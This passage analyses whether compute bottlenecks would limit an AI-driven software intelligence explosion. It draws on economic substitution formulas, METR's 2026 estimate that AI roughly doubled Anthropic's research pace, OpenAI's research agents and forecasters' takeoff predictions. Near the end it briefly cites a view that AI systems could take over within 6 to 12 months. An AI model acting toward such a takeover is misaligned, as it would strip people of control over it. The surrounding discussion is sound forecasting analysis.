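The case for a bottleneck is that researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work, and experiments need chips. Once a company is using its chips as well as possible, more AI researchers don't help. Progress then slows because later ideas take more experiments to find.

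Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) restates Epoch AI's version of this argument using a standard formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the speed of progress in AI software, K is the amount of compute, L is the amount of thinking and α is the weight on compute. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = −1 the formula is exactly Amdahl's law. When ρ is below zero, more thinking can't push progress past a maximum speed, but when ρ is zero there is no maximum.

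Epoch AI took its example from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which implies a ρ of about −0.4. With compute fixed and equal weights on the two inputs, the formula gives these speeds, where 1 is today's:

| ρ | 50 times the thinking | A million times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 4.9 | 24 | 32 |
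| −0.1 | 5.8 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 1,000 | No limit |

With 50 times the thinking, the whole range of values gives speeds between 2 and 7. The disagreement matters only later, when AI systems do thousands or millions of times as much thinking as people do now. The table also assumes that compute and thinking limit progress equally today. A company already short of good researchers would gain more from extra thinking.

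Forethought gives several reasons to expect a ρ closer to zero in AI research than in factories. The factory data cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of workers to machines, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, twice as many if a new method halves the compute that a model needs.

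A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

Forethought finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It bases this largely on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking, so this is an informed guess. Forethought estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defined as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without new hardware.

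Direct measurement hasn't settled the matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits the same kind of formula to data from four AI companies. Thinking can easily replace compute in one version of the formula, but not in another that accounts for the growing size of the largest AI models.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, argues in *Updates from METR report* (November 2026) that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute. This rules out the strictest bottleneck views, on which faster growth in labour alone makes little difference, but not a bottleneck that appears later, which Davidson always considered the most plausible kind. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't find them without more chips. In a discussion in Epoch AI's newsletter,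 one participant who had written a post on the subject likewise treats the bottleneck as a matter of degree, saying that experiments obviously need compute and that the open question is how much this lowers the chance of an explosion.

### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

The doubling that Davidson mentions comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

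Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck in the year ahead.

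Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
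2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally (the case ρ = 0), labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace may now take about 10 times the labour.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. If that is right, and software is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that labour used to take up 65% to 73% of research time. This range includes the 70% in the first example, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

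Cotra compares the effect to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring more people, however many. If so, serial speed is an important part of the gain. But METR's estimate of the overall pace can't be used to tell how much of the gain came from long chains of thought and how much from many agents writing code at once.

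Other evidence suggests that AI speeds up some parts of research far more than others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually matched or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, but were weaker where the work called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The newest models came close, while those of a year earlier had been clearly inadequate. Epoch AI also found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

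In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and the company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments.

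In November, OpenAI gave figures for how well AI agents do the work its own researchers assign them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. Their time horizon on this work is therefore about three hours or less, far below METR's best figure of 27 hours for public models.

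Even where AI writes code well, software releases may not increase as much as coding output. Suppose a company's coding output rises by 180% but its releases rise by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, coding would have been about 36% of the work of releasing software before the increase. Review, testing and deciding what to build could account for much of the rest.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is an example of a project that consisted almost entirely of thinking. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the cost of the computation in the millions of dollars.

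The agents did about 100 years of work in 88 hours, so much of it must have been done in parallel. But each agent could also reason at length. At 50 tokens a second, one agent could write about 16 million tokens in that time, which is 66 weeks of full-time human thought by Aschenbrenner's conversion. No line of reasoning in the project could have been longer at that speed, even if the agents passed results to one another.

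Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, an article from a Chinese technology site, describes the agents' work as a loop of constructing, correcting and checking. Such a loop can use parallel search to speed up each step, but the steps still have to come in order. Suppose, for illustration, that each round takes four hours and that an attempt at the next step succeeds once in 2,000 tries. With 10,000 agents, at least one almost certainly succeeds in each round, so the project can take 22 steps in 88 hours. A single agent would need nearly a year per step on average. The number of agents and hours doesn't show how many steps the real proof needed.

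Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) describes Buckmaster and Alpöge's dispute with OpenAI over credit. If they are right, the 88 hours exclude some of the human work of finding the approach.

The result is a poor guide to the speed of AI research because a proof, unlike AI research, needs no training runs. Mathematics belongs near the bottom of the first table, where thinking takes almost all the time and faster thinking helps most.

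### What forecasters said about takeoff in 2026

In early 2026, forecasters who expected a rapid takeoff were moving their dates back. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. At that rate, the takeoff it describes would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same month, Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggested that different expectations about takeoff speed explain most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. Many people who worry little about the risk expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

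METR's report changed several forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that before 2029 an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They based these forecasts on trends in AI's research judgement, the speed-up staff report and the share of research tasks AI performs.

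Paul Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in 2018 but now expects very rapid progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that companies should pause until alignment and security are much better.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a November discussion with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would set off an explosion in software progress within three years on a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil argues that there isn't enough evidence that the feedback loop can continue through many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo argues that AI companies are close to automating the whole research process, after which AI's other weaknesses should disappear quickly. Neither bases his argument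 on serial depth.

Davidson took a position between the two. The METR report persuaded him that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, but it only moderately changed his estimate of whether progress would then keep accelerating. Even without that acceleration, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster. At three times the pace, ten years of progress would take a little over three years, which would be very fast by historical standards but still a gradual takeoff in the sense used here.
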